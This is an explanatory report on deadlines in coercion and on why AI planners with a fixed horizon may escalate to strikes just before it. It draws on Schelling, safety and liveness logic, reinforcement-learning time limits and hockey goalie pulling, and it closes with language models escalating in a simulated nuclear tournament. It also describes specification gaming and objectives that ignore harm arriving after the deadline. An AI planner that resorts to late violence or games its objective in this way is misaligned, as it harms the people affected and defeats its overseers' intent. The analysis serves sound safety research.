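# Deadlines and escalation when AI planners pursue coercive aims

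## Why does compelling an adversary need a deadline when deterring one does not?

In the study of international conflict, coercion means changing what an adversary chooses to do by threatening harm or inflicting a limited amount of it. Deterrence uses a threat to keep an adversary from starting something, as when a government warns its neighbour not to cross a border. Compellence uses a threat or limited force to make an adversary do something, or stop or undo something already under way. The economist Thomas Schelling (1966) coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment* after finding fault with several existing words. A government that tells its neighbour to leave a province it has already occupied is compelling, and will eventually be asked when the neighbour has to be out.

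The adversary makes the final decision in both compellence and deterrence. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, a primer for military officers, contrasts coercion with what Schelling called brute force. An army can drive occupiers out of a province whatever they decide, but if a government only threatens them, they may decide to stay. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five empirical studies and concluded that compellence succeeds about 35 percent of the time.

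A planner here is an AI system that chooses or recommends a sequence of actions to score well on a stated objective. The objective is the rule for scoring its results, and may be a written instruction or a reward function, which is a formula that assigns a number to each outcome. An instruction to get the garrison out of the province by 1 June gives the planner a compellent aim and a deadline. If nothing after 1 June affects the score, the planner also has a finite horizon, meaning a fixed last step. Neither a withdrawal nor the outbreak of war on 2 June would then change the score.

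Objectives also go wrong in a more familiar way, through specification gaming, which means scoring well on the objective as written while missing what its author intended. Schelling mentions, for a different purpose, a father who demands that his son's school grades improve. If the son drops physics for an easier subject and brings home a better report at the end of term, he has met the demand on time, even though his father wanted him to learn some physics.

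### Schelling's argument about time

Schelling's argument starts with who has to move first. A government that wants to deter digs in or lays a minefield, then waits, leaving the next move to its opponent. A driver who parks across a road is in the same position, because anyone who objects must decide whether to cause a collision. Making the parked driver move is harder. The objector has to approach so fast that he can't stop, so that only the parked driver can prevent the crash.

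A deterrent threat takes effect whenever the opponent crosses the line, and the side making it can wait indefinitely because it wants nothing to happen. The side making a compellent threat has to say when the opponent must act. Schelling writes that "there has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes," and that a threatening move without one is merely a posture. He compares such a move to an advance out of Zeno's paradoxes, in which the attacker forever crosses part of the remaining distance and never arrives, so the opponent has no reason to get out of the way.

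Suppose the occupier would lose 10 by leaving the province and 50 by being bombed, and that it fully believes the threat. Given a deadline, it leaves, because 10 is less than 50. Without one, it only has to choose each day between leaving today and leaving tomorrow. Tomorrow is at least as good, since it holds the province for another day and no bombs fall in the meantime. The same reasoning applies the next day, so the threat can fail even though the occupier believes it and bombing would be five times as bad as leaving. Deterrence with the same numbers needs no deadline. The neighbour would gain 10 by crossing the border but lose 50 in the bombing that followed, whatever day it crossed, so it always does better to stay at home.

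Delay can also improve the target's position. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, discusses an exchange from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviets had said they would answer an American question about nuclear weapons moving toward Cuba "in due course". Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, replied that he was prepared to wait until hell froze over. Slantchev calls this "exceedingly bad strategy" because the Soviets needed to stall only until the missiles were working, after which the same demand would have been far more dangerous to enforce. He suggests the United States should have asked for an answer within 24 hours and promised to strike if none came.

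A coercer that sets a deadline must also decide how much time to give. With too little time, the target cannot comply even if it wants to, and with too much it doesn't need to, partly because the coercer cannot keep up the pressure forever. Schelling points out that a compellent action may become too costly or risky to sustain, may exhaust itself, or may exhaust the opponent, who then has nothing left to lose. The pressure has to produce compliance before any of these happens.

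The timetable of the pressure must therefore match the time that compliance takes. Schelling's example is a threat to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month. On Thursday, nobody can yet know whether the Russians will meet that deadline, so the United States must either bomb a government that may already be complying or let the threat lapse and show the Russians that it might not carry out its threats. In his other example, the pressure ends too early. The United States threatens six weeks of bombing in North Vietnam that will stop once the Vietcong, the insurgents in the South, have been quiet for six months. The six weeks would be over long before anyone could observe six months of quiet.

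A short deadline rules out some demands, such as staying out of a place or paying tribute over years, because complying with them takes longer than a crisis lasts. Schelling argues that for these demands the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can repeat. He cites the British practice of bombing the villages of rebellious tribes, after a warning so that people could leave. The British demanded a fine and hostages along with an end to the raids, partly so that they could enforce the terms later without bombing again. A coercer who switches from slow to intense pressure must also change its demands, because only those that the target can meet quickly are useful in an intense crisis.

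### "Never", "eventually" and "by Friday"

Computer scientists arrived at the same contrast while trying to prove things about programs, and their version makes clear what a date adds. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property says that some bad thing never happens, for instance that a program never divides by zero. A liveness property says that some good thing eventually happens, for instance that every request eventually gets a response. ("Safety" is a term of logic here, and a safety property need not make anybody safe.)

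The exact definitions use σ for a complete run, σᵢ for its first *i* states, α for any finite beginning and β for any endless continuation.

- *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ that breaks *P*, there is some point *i* after which nothing can repair the damage: σᵢβ breaks *P* for every β.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has at least one continuation β such that αβ satisfies *P*.

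A deterrent demand can be written as a safety property, "X never happens", where X is crossing the border. If troops cross on day 40, the record of the first forty days is enough to show that the demand was violated, and no later good conduct can change that.

An undated compellent demand has the form "Y happens eventually", where Y is the garrison's departure. If an observer declares on day *n* that the demand has failed, the record so far is finite, and the garrison could still leave on day *n* + 1, so that the whole history satisfies the demand. The same argument works for every *n*. In Alpern and Schneider's phrase, "no partial execution is irremediable." As long as the garrison is still able to leave, no one can establish on any finite date that the demand has failed. The Soviet answer "in due course" was also undated, so the Soviets could have gone on giving it without ever being caught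 in a breach.

Adding a date changes the logical type of a demand. A demand that the garrison leave by time T fails at an identifiable moment, when T passes and the garrison is still there. According to the encyclopedia site WordDisk, a statement that something good happens within a specific time is a safety property, while the weaker statement that some time bound exists is a liveness property.

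| Demand | When can one know that the target has met it? | When can one know that it has failed? | Effect of the target's doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X never happens | At no finite date | The moment X happens | The demand holds |
| Y happens eventually | The moment Y happens | At no finite date | The question stays open |
| Y happens by T | The moment Y happens, up to T | At T | The demand fails |

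The table implies, somewhat oddly, that a dated compellent demand belongs logically with deterrent demands, since both are safety properties and both can fail on a particular day. They differ in practice, as the last column shows, because a target that does nothing satisfies a deterrent demand but breaks a dated compellent one. A coercer therefore has to push the target to act when compelling, but can wait when deterring.

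Many real demands combine a "by T" with a "never", as in "Leave by 1 June and do not come back." Alpern and Schneider show that two safety properties taken together make another safety property, so the combined demand can still fail on a definite day. An observer can confirm on 1 June that the target has left, but no one can ever certify that it has met the whole demand for good, because it could still come back.

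Without a deadline, a planner may put off acting forever. Suppose its objective awards 1 if the garrison ever leaves and 0 otherwise, and the planner could bring about the departure on any day it chose. Acting today and acting tomorrow are both worth 1, and the planner will face the same tie tomorrow. If it resolves ties in favour of waiting, it will never act and never get the garrison out, yet no one could say on any particular day that it had failed. The people who train or test the planner also need a verdict while they can still use it. Adding a deadline T to the objective solves both problems. An objective that gives a slightly lower reward for each day of delay would also break the tie, but a deadline is the simplest remedy and the one people try first.

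People often leave out deadlines without noticing, because other people fill them in. In *Safety and Liveness*, the software writer Hillel Wayne gives the example of a message about meeting a friend for brunch. If the message arrives ten days later, it has arrived "eventually" but is useless. Wayne calls these unstated bounds implicit timescales. A planner scored on the literal word "eventually" has no reason to supply the timescale that a friend would assume.

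### Compelling without a date

Compelling an adversary does not always need a deadline, although Schelling says there "has to be" one. He gives two counterexamples earlier in the same chapter. Landlords, he observes, rarely throw tenants out by force. They turn off the water and electricity and let the discomfort mount until the tenants leave. In June 1945, French troops under de Gaulle were occupying part of northern Italy, contrary to Allied plans, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. In Schelling's account, Truman set no deadline, and the French withdrew.

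A blockade works in a similar way. Its effects build gradually, and the blockading side never faces a single dreadful decision at which its nerve might fail, which Schelling counts as an advantage. He notes that compellence often means punishing the adversary *until* it acts, whereas deterrence means punishing it *if* it acts.

In each of these cases, waiting harms the target. If every day of delay does the occupier 3 units of harm, and another day in the province is worth only 1, then the occupier who preferred to leave tomorrow is now better off leaving today, even without a deadline. A deadline is necessary when the punishment comes all at once, because an air strike held in reserve hurts no more on the thirtieth day than on the third. Schelling's sentence therefore rests on a broader requirement that delay must hurt the target, and setting a deadline is the usual way to meet it when the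 threat is a single blow. Truman did not have to name a date for the French army because it had limited stocks of fuel and food, and the day they ran out would serve as the deadline.

The political scientist Alexander George sorted these possibilities into types. George wrote about "coercive diplomacy", by which he meant the defensive part of compellence: getting an adversary to stop or undo something it has already begun. He avoided Schelling's word because it covers aggressors and defenders alike, and because it suggested to him an almost exclusive reliance on threats. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, sets out George's four variants:

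- An *ultimatum* contains a demand, a time limit for compliance, and a credible and potent threat of punishment.
- A *tacit ultimatum* leaves at least one of those elements implicit.
- *Try and see* means making a demand with no explicit threat or time limit, and waiting for the response.
- A *gradual turning of the screw* rests on a threat to increase the pressure by degrees.

George and Simons (1994), in *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, give examples of each approach. In the summer of 1941, the United States cut off oil to Japan while demanding that it leave China. George and Simons class the embargo as a "tacit ultimatum" because Japan needed imported oil to fuel its forces, which created urgency without a set date. They class the American approach to Bosnia in early 1993, which combined demands with allusions to air power, as "try and see." They class the increasingly severe United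 Nations sanctions on Iraq in 1990 as a "turning of the screw," which the Security Council replaced in late November with an ultimatum to leave Kuwait.

The seven American attempts at coercion in George and Simons's collection are too few, and each involves too many other factors, to settle whether a time limit helps. Four used an explicit or tacit ultimatum: Japan in 1941, Laos in 1961–62, Cuba in 1962 and Iraq in 1990–91. These include the only two clear successes, Laos and Cuba, and two of the three clear failures, Japan and Iraq. The third clear failure was Vietnam in 1965, where President Johnson held back from an ultimatum, possibly because he did not want to carry out the all-out air attacks that a refusal would have called for. George and Simons warn against crediting the ultimatum with the successes, since Kennedy also offered substantial concessions in both crises.

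*The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, a 2023 book by the strategist Tim Sweijs, draws on a larger collection, 87 ultimata issued between 1920 and 2020, and rejects the common view that the strategy is risky. It sorts ultimata by purpose into four types, one of which is the plain bluff. This is better evidence about how ultimata turn out, but every ultimatum has a time limit by definition, so the collection cannot show what the same demands would have achieved without one. The case for deadlines still rests mostly on the reasoning about delay, which seems sound, and only a little on the historical record.

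A demand that an opponent stop something it is already doing, such as flying over a government's territory or harassing its ships, has features of both deterrence and compellence. The "by when" problem is present, because the opponent will carry on until something makes it stop. The "how much" problem may be absent. A demand to end overflights means no flights at all, which is as clear as any deterrent line, but a demand to end support for an insurgency is much less clear, because the activity is hard to define and hard to see. This report counts stopping an act as compellence, because the timing is what matters for a planner.

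The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how a government can use the overlap. The United States had a compellent aim, which was to get the missiles removed, but they could stay in Cuba indefinitely. Kennedy put a naval blockade around the island. The blockade could not remove the missiles, but it drew a line at sea where American ships could wait, as a deterring power does. The Soviet government had about forty-eight hours to tell its ships whether to seek a collision. Nobody needed to announce that deadline because the speed of the ships set it.

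### Three kinds of time

People use "the deadline" to mean several quantities that can differ, and the differences matter when an AI planner is involved. The announced deadline is the date given to the target. The internal deadline is the date after which the planner earns no further credit under its own objective. Compliance time is how long the target needs to meet the demand once it has decided to give in.

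Take the garrison again, and suppose it needs 20 days to pack up and leave. If the announced deadline is day 15, the garrison cannot comply, so the threat gives it no reason to try. If the announced deadline is day 30, it can wait until day 10 to start and still meet the demand. But if the planner's internal deadline is day 25, a garrison that starts on day 10 and finishes on day 30 has done everything asked of it, and the planner's objective still records a failure on day 25. In general, the target must start by min(*A*, *T*) − *C*, where *A* is the announced deadline, *T* the internal one and *C* the compliance time. Here that is day 5, but the target knows only about *A* and believes it has until day 10.

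From day 5 onward, the planner and the garrison are working to different deadlines. On day 24, a garrison that is complying on schedule is as worthless to the planner as one that is defying the threat, unless the planner can make it act sooner. We can calculate whether escalating would then benefit the planner. If the planner's internal deadline were day 40, it could give the garrison ten days' grace after the announced date without losing anything.

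Governments have long distinguished the dates they announce from the dates that govern their actions. The ultimatum to Iraq named 15 January 1991, but according to George and Simons, it originally left open when military operations might begin after that date. The date instead marked the start of something closer to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses. It took on the character of a true deadline only as the day approached. Officials could let the date's meaning shift because that meaning was in their heads, whereas an internal deadline in an AI planner's objective stays fixed until somebody edits the objective.

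Compliance time is often the hardest of these quantities to know. Schelling notes that in the Cuban case it was clear what the United States wanted and that the Soviets could do it, and fairly clear how quickly. In Vietnam, the American government probably did not know how much control Hanoi had over the Vietcong, and Hanoi may not have known either. Nobody could have said how long it would take to see results if Hanoi withdrew its support. Anyone who sets a deadline in such a case, whether for an announcement or an objective, is guessing.

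### What military planning systems do in 2026

Military AI in 2026 mostly speeds up staff work. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, provides AI agents for planning and simulation at the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing the trade outlet Breaking Defense, the agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a job that used to take specialist programmers weeks, and planning teams in an independent test completed their mission analysis 36 percent faster with no loss of quality. The contractor, Scale AI, uses the same figure in the title of an advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, so it deserves some caution. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper,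 2026) reports that Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. It also reports that, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, the system helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, during the war with Iran.

None of these systems, as publicly described, pursues a coercive aim on its own, and no other published military system is known to do so. A planner with its own compellent aim and a date in its objective exists so far only in theory and in researchers' simulated crises. Political leaders choose whom to compel and by when, commanders choose the operations, and the software analyses, simulates and suggests. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) also describes a newer tool as a source of options for commanders, and notes persistent concern about how to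 govern such agents. It is harder to establish how much the humans really decide. At 340 targets a day, a commander's approval could mean careful review or very little, and the material promoting Thunderforge itself lists automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the machine proposes, among the risks to manage. The Pentagon also wants more autonomy, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed in October.

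## Why would a planner escalate just before its deadline?

Late escalation is a jump to more violent or riskier action because little time remains. Suppose a planner is trying to make a garrison leave a province by an internal deadline. If the garrison is still there a day before the deadline, the planner gives up very little by attacking, because waiting is unlikely to achieve much in the time left. A planner can reach this decision without panicking or liking force, just by comparing what it expects to achieve by attacking and by waiting before the deadline.

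### Working backward from the last turn

Backward induction is the standard way to find the best plan when there is a fixed last turn. It starts with the last turn, where the best action is easy to see because nothing follows. That action gives the value of reaching the last turn with the aim still unmet. Backward induction then uses this value to compare the actions available on the turn before, and works back to the start in the same way.

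Suppose the planner's objective assigns 100 to compliance by the deadline and 0 to failure. (That 0 is the terminal value here, meaning the value the objective assigns to the situation at the deadline.) Each turn, the planner either applies pressure, such as by keeping up a blockade, or strikes. Pressure has a 10 percent chance of producing compliance and carries no penalty. A strike has a 50 percent chance and subtracts 30 from the planner's score whether or not it works. The chances stay the same from turn to turn, and the campaign ends if the garrison complies.

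Let *v* be the value of carrying on after a turn that fails. Then:

- Pressure is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9*v*, or 10 + 0.9*v*.
- A strike is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 + 0.5*v*, or 20 + 0.5*v*.

Striking is better when 20 + 0.5*v* is more than 10 + 0.9*v*, which happens only when *v* is below 25.

| Turns left | *v* | Worth of pressure | Worth of a strike | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | Strike |
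| 2 | 20 | 28 | 30 | Strike |
| 3 | 30 | 37 | 35 | Pressure |
| 4 | 37 | 43.3 | 38.5 | Pressure |

On the last turn nothing follows a failure, so *v* is 0 and striking is worth 20, against 10 for pressure. Reaching that turn with the garrison still in place is therefore worth 20, which is *v* for the turn before. Striking is better there too, but only by 30 to 28. With three turns left, *v* is 30 and pressure is the better choice. Further from the deadline *v* is higher still, so the planner strikes only in the last two turns.

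In a ten-turn campaign, the planner applies pressure for eight turns and strikes in the last two if the target still hasn't complied. The probability that all eight turns of pressure fail and the planner strikes is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. The planner gains compliance 89 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent if it used pressure alone for all ten turns.

The planner's score improves much less than those percentages suggest. Pressure alone scores 65.1 and the best plan scores 69.9, because the penalty for strikes averages 19.4 and cancels most of what they gain. Whether the plan is worth following also depends on the penalty assigned to each strike. If the objective sets it at 30 but the true harm is above about 37, the planner's plan is worse than never striking.

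With no deadline and no discounting (a success counts the same whenever it comes), the planner never strikes, because pressure is certain to work eventually and *v* is therefore 100 on every turn. A distant deadline makes a strike less likely but doesn't rule it out. The planner still intends to strike in the last two turns, but only 15 percent of twenty-turn campaigns get that far, compared with 73 percent of five-turn campaigns.

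More generally, if success is worth *W*, pressure works with probability *p*, and a strike works with a higher probability *q* at a cost *c*, then striking is better when *v* < *W* − *c*/(*q* − *p*). An outside observer can see little of this, because a planner that will strike on the ninth turn behaves for the first eight turns exactly like one that will never strike.

### Learned behaviour

A planner can learn to act differently as time runs out without anyone programming it to. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when only rewards earned before a time limit count, an agent may learn to take riskier actions as the limit approaches. Their simplest example has two states. The agent can stay in the first and earn nothing, or jump to the second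 and earn 1, but it then cannot leave and loses 1 on every later step. The best policy is to stay in the first state until the final step and then jump.

Another of their tests resembles the choice between pressure and strikes. The agent drives a car stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step, staying in the queue gives it a 50 percent chance of moving up one place, while trying to overtake gives it an 80 percent chance of moving up and a 10 percent chance of a collision that ends the episode. For a car one place from the exit, backward induction shows that overtaking is better with one step left, with an 80 percent chance of reaching the exit against 50 percent for staying. With two steps left, staying in the queue is better, by 90 percent to 88, because a car that fails to move still has another try and has not risked a crash. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent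 that could see the time remaining learned to adjust its risk-taking to that time and to its distance from the exit.

They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to cover as much ground as it could in a fixed time. It learned to hop efficiently and then, just before the end, to throw itself forward and fall. The fall gained a little extra distance, and its consequences came after time ran out.

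An agent must know or be able to infer the time to escalate just before its deadline. Without that information, the best feasible policy in the two-state problem is to stay in place throughout. A planner with a date in its instructions and access to a calendar has that information.

### When force comes in any amount

The strike-or-pressure planner has only two levels of force, so its escalation comes as a jump. Browne (1999), in *Reaching goals by a deadline*, solved a version in which the decision-maker can raise or lower the stakes continuously. An investor wants to reach a target sum by a fixed date and cares only about the probability of reaching it. At any moment the investor can move money between cash and a risky asset, or borrow to buy more of the asset. If cash earns no interest, the best amount to hold in the risky asset is

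stake = *b* · φ(Φ⁻¹(*x*/*b*)) / (σ√(*T* − *t*))

Here *b* is the target, *x* is present wealth, *T* − *t* is the time left and σ measures how much the asset's price fluctuates. Φ⁻¹(*x*/*b*) is the point on the normal distribution's bell curve with a share *x*/*b* of the area to its left, and φ gives the height of the curve at that point.

The numerator depends on how uncertain the result is. It is largest when the investor is halfway to the target and shrinks toward zero as wealth nears either the target or zero. The denominator depends on the time left. For an investor who stays in the same position, the stake grows as one over the square root of the time left, so it doubles whenever the time left falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

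Suppose the target is 100, the investor has 50, and the asset fluctuates by 20 percent a year. With four years left, the formula gives a stake of about 100. With one year left it gives about 200, and with three months left about 400, or eight times what the investor owns. For an investor who already has 99, it gives a stake of only about 13 with a year left. Many investors who follow this policy never make the very large bets, because by the time the deadline is close they are no longer in the middle, having either nearly reached the target or lost nearly everything.

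The formula doesn't include the asset's expected return. As long as that return is better than cash, an investor with a tiny advantage should make the same bets as one with a large advantage, although the first will succeed less often. The objective counts only whether the investor reaches the goal. If the goal is 100, ending with 99 is as bad as ending with 0, so the investor has no reason to protect the 99. *Hedging goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2023) extends the result to investors who also care how far short they fall.

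Doubt about the outcome matters in a military campaign as it does in a market. A planner has no use for a desperate measure if it is nearly certain to succeed, or if no available measure could save it. The comparison is limited, though, because nobody can adjust force as smoothly or reverse it as easily as an investor can sell a share.

### Gambling for resurrection

Political leaders sometimes face a similar incentive, which political scientists call gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat war as a principal-agent problem in which the head of state is supposed to act on the public's behalf but usually knows far more than the public about how a foreign intervention is going. If the public removes leaders who lose wars, a leader who is losing already expects the worst penalty the public can impose. That leader will lose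 office by making peace now but might keep it if more fighting turns the war around. If it doesn't, the leader still only loses office, while the country suffers through the extra fighting.

The planner in the worked example is more cautious than this leader. It loses 30 points for every strike even if the campaign fails, so two failed strikes leave it with −60. The scoring could instead give every failed campaign 0 and subtract the strike penalties only after a success. A first strike on the last turn would then be worth 0.5 × (100 − 30), or 35, compared with 10 for pressure. The planner would make that strike at any penalty below 80, compared with 40 under the original scoring. Someone who thinks of failure as "zero" could write the second objective without noticing the difference.

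A leader may gamble for resurrection in the middle of a long war, without any deadline, because losses beyond a certain point make no further difference to the leader. A planner with a finite horizon may also gamble because losses after the deadline do not count, even if its objective fully counts every loss before then.

### Pulling the goalie

Ice hockey has a public record of thousands of such decisions. A team losing late in a game can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, which is known as pulling the goalie. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) calculated the best time to do this by backward induction in ten-second steps, using data from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has a 0.65 percent chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When the losing team pulls its goalie, its own chance rises to 1.97 percent and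 its opponent's to 4.30 percent.

This is a bad trade in goals, since the losing team roughly triples its own scoring rate but multiplies its opponent's by more than six. But the league awards points for results, so a team that loses by two goals gets the same number of points as one that loses by one. Conceding another goal early in the game still hurts, because the team then has more goals to make up, but near the end it hardly matters, because a team that fails to score will lose anyway.

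Asness and Brown calculate that in a 60-minute game, a team one goal behind should pull its goalie with 6 minutes 10 seconds left, and a team two goals behind should do it with 13 minutes left. As the strike-or-pressure example would suggest, the best time depends on the odds of scoring. If every scoring chance in the model were half as large, a team one goal behind would pull its goalie with more than twelve minutes left, because waiting would be less likely to bring a goal. If every chance were twice as large, the team would wait until about three minutes were left.

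Nearly all hockey coaches escalate late when their team is behind. Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) finds that over seven seasons, teams that were behind in the last two minutes pulled their goalie 98 percent of the time. Teams one goal behind went on to tie or win about 15 percent of the time, and teams two goals behind about 1 percent.

Hockey coaches wait much longer to pull the goalie than the model recommends. They usually did it a little over one minute before the end, and the average for teams one goal behind moved only about thirty seconds earlier over the seven seasons. An error in the model's numbers probably doesn't explain the gap, because Asness and Brown would have to cut the chance of scoring with six attackers by 60 percent to make one minute the best time. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* offers a likelier explanation,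 that people often avoid a risk of immediate failure even when taking it improves their chances. A coach who concedes an empty-net goal with five minutes left also has to explain the decision to the fans.

NHL teams have been pulling their goalies earlier, closer to the calculated best time. In The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier*, the coach Jared Bednar says that many coaches are now comfortable pulling the goalie with three minutes left. Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL* reports that empty-net goals made up 7.0 percent of all goals early in the 2024–25 season, up from 2.4 percent in 2005–06.

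The hockey record supports the argument that planners will take bigger risks as a deadline approaches, since people who care only about the result by a fixed time do the same. It also suggests that human habits may be a poor guide to when a planner will escalate. A planner that optimises its score has no fans whose reactions might make it reluctant to take risks early. Unless its training has given it a similar reluctance, it will escalate as soon as doing so improves its expected score.

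Hockey differs from coercion because the goals a team concedes into an empty net don't matter after the game, apart from a rarely used tie-breaker on goal difference. The coach's objective and the coach's interest in the game therefore end at the same time. But a government that bombs a garrison on 31 May still has to deal with the garrison's country on 2 June, whether or not the planner's objective covers that day.

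### The other horizon effect

The effect of a deadline is easy to confuse with the "horizon effect" in computer chess. Hans Berliner, who named the horizon effect, traced it to the way programs stop searching in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973). A chess program of the time looked a fixed number of moves ahead, scored each position it reached with a formula, and chose the line with the best score. Anything beyond that depth, as his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), puts it, "does not exist as far as the program is concerned."

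In Berliner's best-known example, Black's pawns are about to trap a white bishop. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* notes that any human player can see at once that the bishop is lost. A program that looks three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one player) finds that it can first attack something else with a pawn. Black has to reply, which delays the loss of the bishop until after the third half-move, so the program scores the bishop as saved. On its next turn the threat is still there, and the program gives up something more to delay it again. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

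He also described a positive form, in which a program grabs a gain too soon. In one position, the program has a pawn close to becoming a queen and pushes it at once, which lets Black give up a knight to stop it. Two quiet bishop moves first would have forced the pawn through without allowing that exchange, but the program didn't search far enough ahead to find this larger gain. This behavior looks much like late escalation, since the program takes what it can get before the limit of its search.

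The cause is different, though. The program's objective, winning the game, has no early cut-off. The cut-off is in its search and moves forward one turn each time the program moves. A planner with a deadline has a fixed cut-off in its objective, so it may strike even if it searches every possibility perfectly.

The strike-or-pressure example can show both effects. If the planner has no deadline but looks only two turns ahead and counts everything beyond as zero, it always plans as if two turns remain. It therefore strikes on every turn from the first until the garrison complies. If it looks three turns ahead instead, it presses on every turn and never strikes. With the ten-turn deadline restored and a search that covers all ten turns, it presses for eight turns and strikes on the ninth and tenth.

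More computing power therefore helps with the horizon effect, but no amount of search removes a deadline in the objective. Berliner warned that searching slightly deeper in chess only moves the horizon, and he wanted programs to keep analysing unsettled positions until they became quiet. A search that reached the end of the game would remove the effect altogether, though. When the deadline is in the objective, a more capable planner will time its strikes more accurately.

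### When a deadline brings early escalation, or none

A deadline doesn't always produce a late strike. On the last turn of the worked example, *v* is zero. A strike then raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, which is worth 40, and carries a penalty of 30. If the penalty were above 40, the planner would not strike even on that turn. With a penalty of 35 it strikes only on the last turn, and with a penalty of 20 it strikes in the last three. Giving some credit for an unfinished campaign also changes the result, because *v* is then above zero at the end.

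Whether a planner escalates just before its deadline depends largely on which losses its objective counts. Suppose a strike causes a loss of 45, of which 15 is immediate and 30 comes from retaliation three turns later. A planner that counted the full loss would never strike, because 45 is more than the 40 it could gain. But if it strikes with three turns left or fewer, the retaliation arrives after the deadline and the recorded loss is only 15, so it will strike on each of the last three turns. The deadline therefore makes the loss from using force look smaller near the end of the campaign, as well as making patience less valuable.

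The planner also has no reason to strike if pressure works nearly as well as force. If the chance that pressure succeeds rises from 10 percent a turn to 25 percent, a strike adds only 25 percentage points to the chance of success, too little to justify its penalty of 30, so the planner keeps applying pressure until the deadline. If pressure has only a 5 percent chance of succeeding each turn, the planner starts striking one turn earlier than in the original example.

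Sometimes no action can succeed in the time left. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent loses a point for each move and gains 20 or 50 for reaching a goal. Their time-aware agent went to the nearest goal if it had enough steps left, and otherwise stayed where it was. Similarly, a planner that counts strikes against its own score will do nothing drastic if the garrison needs twenty days to leave and only five remain, unless it can make the garrison leave faster.

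Force may also work better early, before the target has prepared its defenses. Suppose a strike has an 80 percent chance of success on the first turn and 20 percent afterward, with everything else unchanged. Later strikes are never worthwhile. In a five-turn campaign, striking on the first turn is worth 56.9 and pressing is worth 41.0, so the planner opens with a strike and presses from then on. In a ten-turn campaign, pressing is worth 65.1 and the opening strike 62.3, so the planner never strikes. The shorter deadline still causes the violence, but it happens at the start, when an observer watching for last-minute escalation would not be looking for it.

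The best time to escalate can depend as much on a planner's situation as on how much time is left. Zia Zaman and Hong Ming Tan show this for hockey in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*. They added the position of the puck to the Asness and Brown model and assumed that a coach who pulls the goalie cannot reverse the decision for about a minute. In their model, a team one goal behind should pull its goalie with 550 seconds left if play is starting near the opponent's goal, but only with 10 seconds left if it is starting near its own.

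A planner can also use force early for reasons unrelated to a deadline. Blockades and sanctions usually do some harm to the side that imposes them. If each turn of pressure reduced the planner's payoff by 7, the planner would strike from the first turn, with or without a deadline, because slow pressure would take too much out of the eventual gain.

A planner may also strike late because it has learned that pressure isn't working, even if it has no deadline. Suppose there is no deadline and a 50 percent chance that pressure can never move the garrison. Otherwise, pressure works 20 percent of the time each turn. Each turn of pressure carries a penalty of 1. Each strike carries a penalty of 30 and works half the time, whether or not pressure can move the garrison. Each time pressure fails, it becomes more likely that pressure can never work. The best plan is to press for eleven turns and strike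 from the twelfth onward. In a log of the campaign, this would look very much like a planner running out of time. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to move the deadline, keep everything else the same, and see whether the timing of the strikes changes with it.

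## What have AI systems done when given deadlines in tests?

Researchers have tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, in simulated crises and business tasks with time limits. The models often behaved more violently or more carelessly when they had a deadline. It is hard to tell how much of this the deadline caused, because most of the tests also changed other things, such as the stakes or the goal.

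### A nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games. Nine games were open-ended, with a cap of 40 turns. The other twelve had enforced deadlines of 12, 15 or 20 turns, which the models knew about.

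On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and both sides chose at the same time. They had 30 options, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. These ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional attacks and limited nuclear strikes to strategic nuclear war. Each option had a score between −95 and 1,000 (450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target, for example), but the models saw only the descriptions.

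The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. A lead of five points won the game outright, which Payne calls a knockout. If neither side had done so by the deadline, the side with more territory won. Any action from nuclear signalling (125) upward had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps, and only the side responsible knew that this was unintended.

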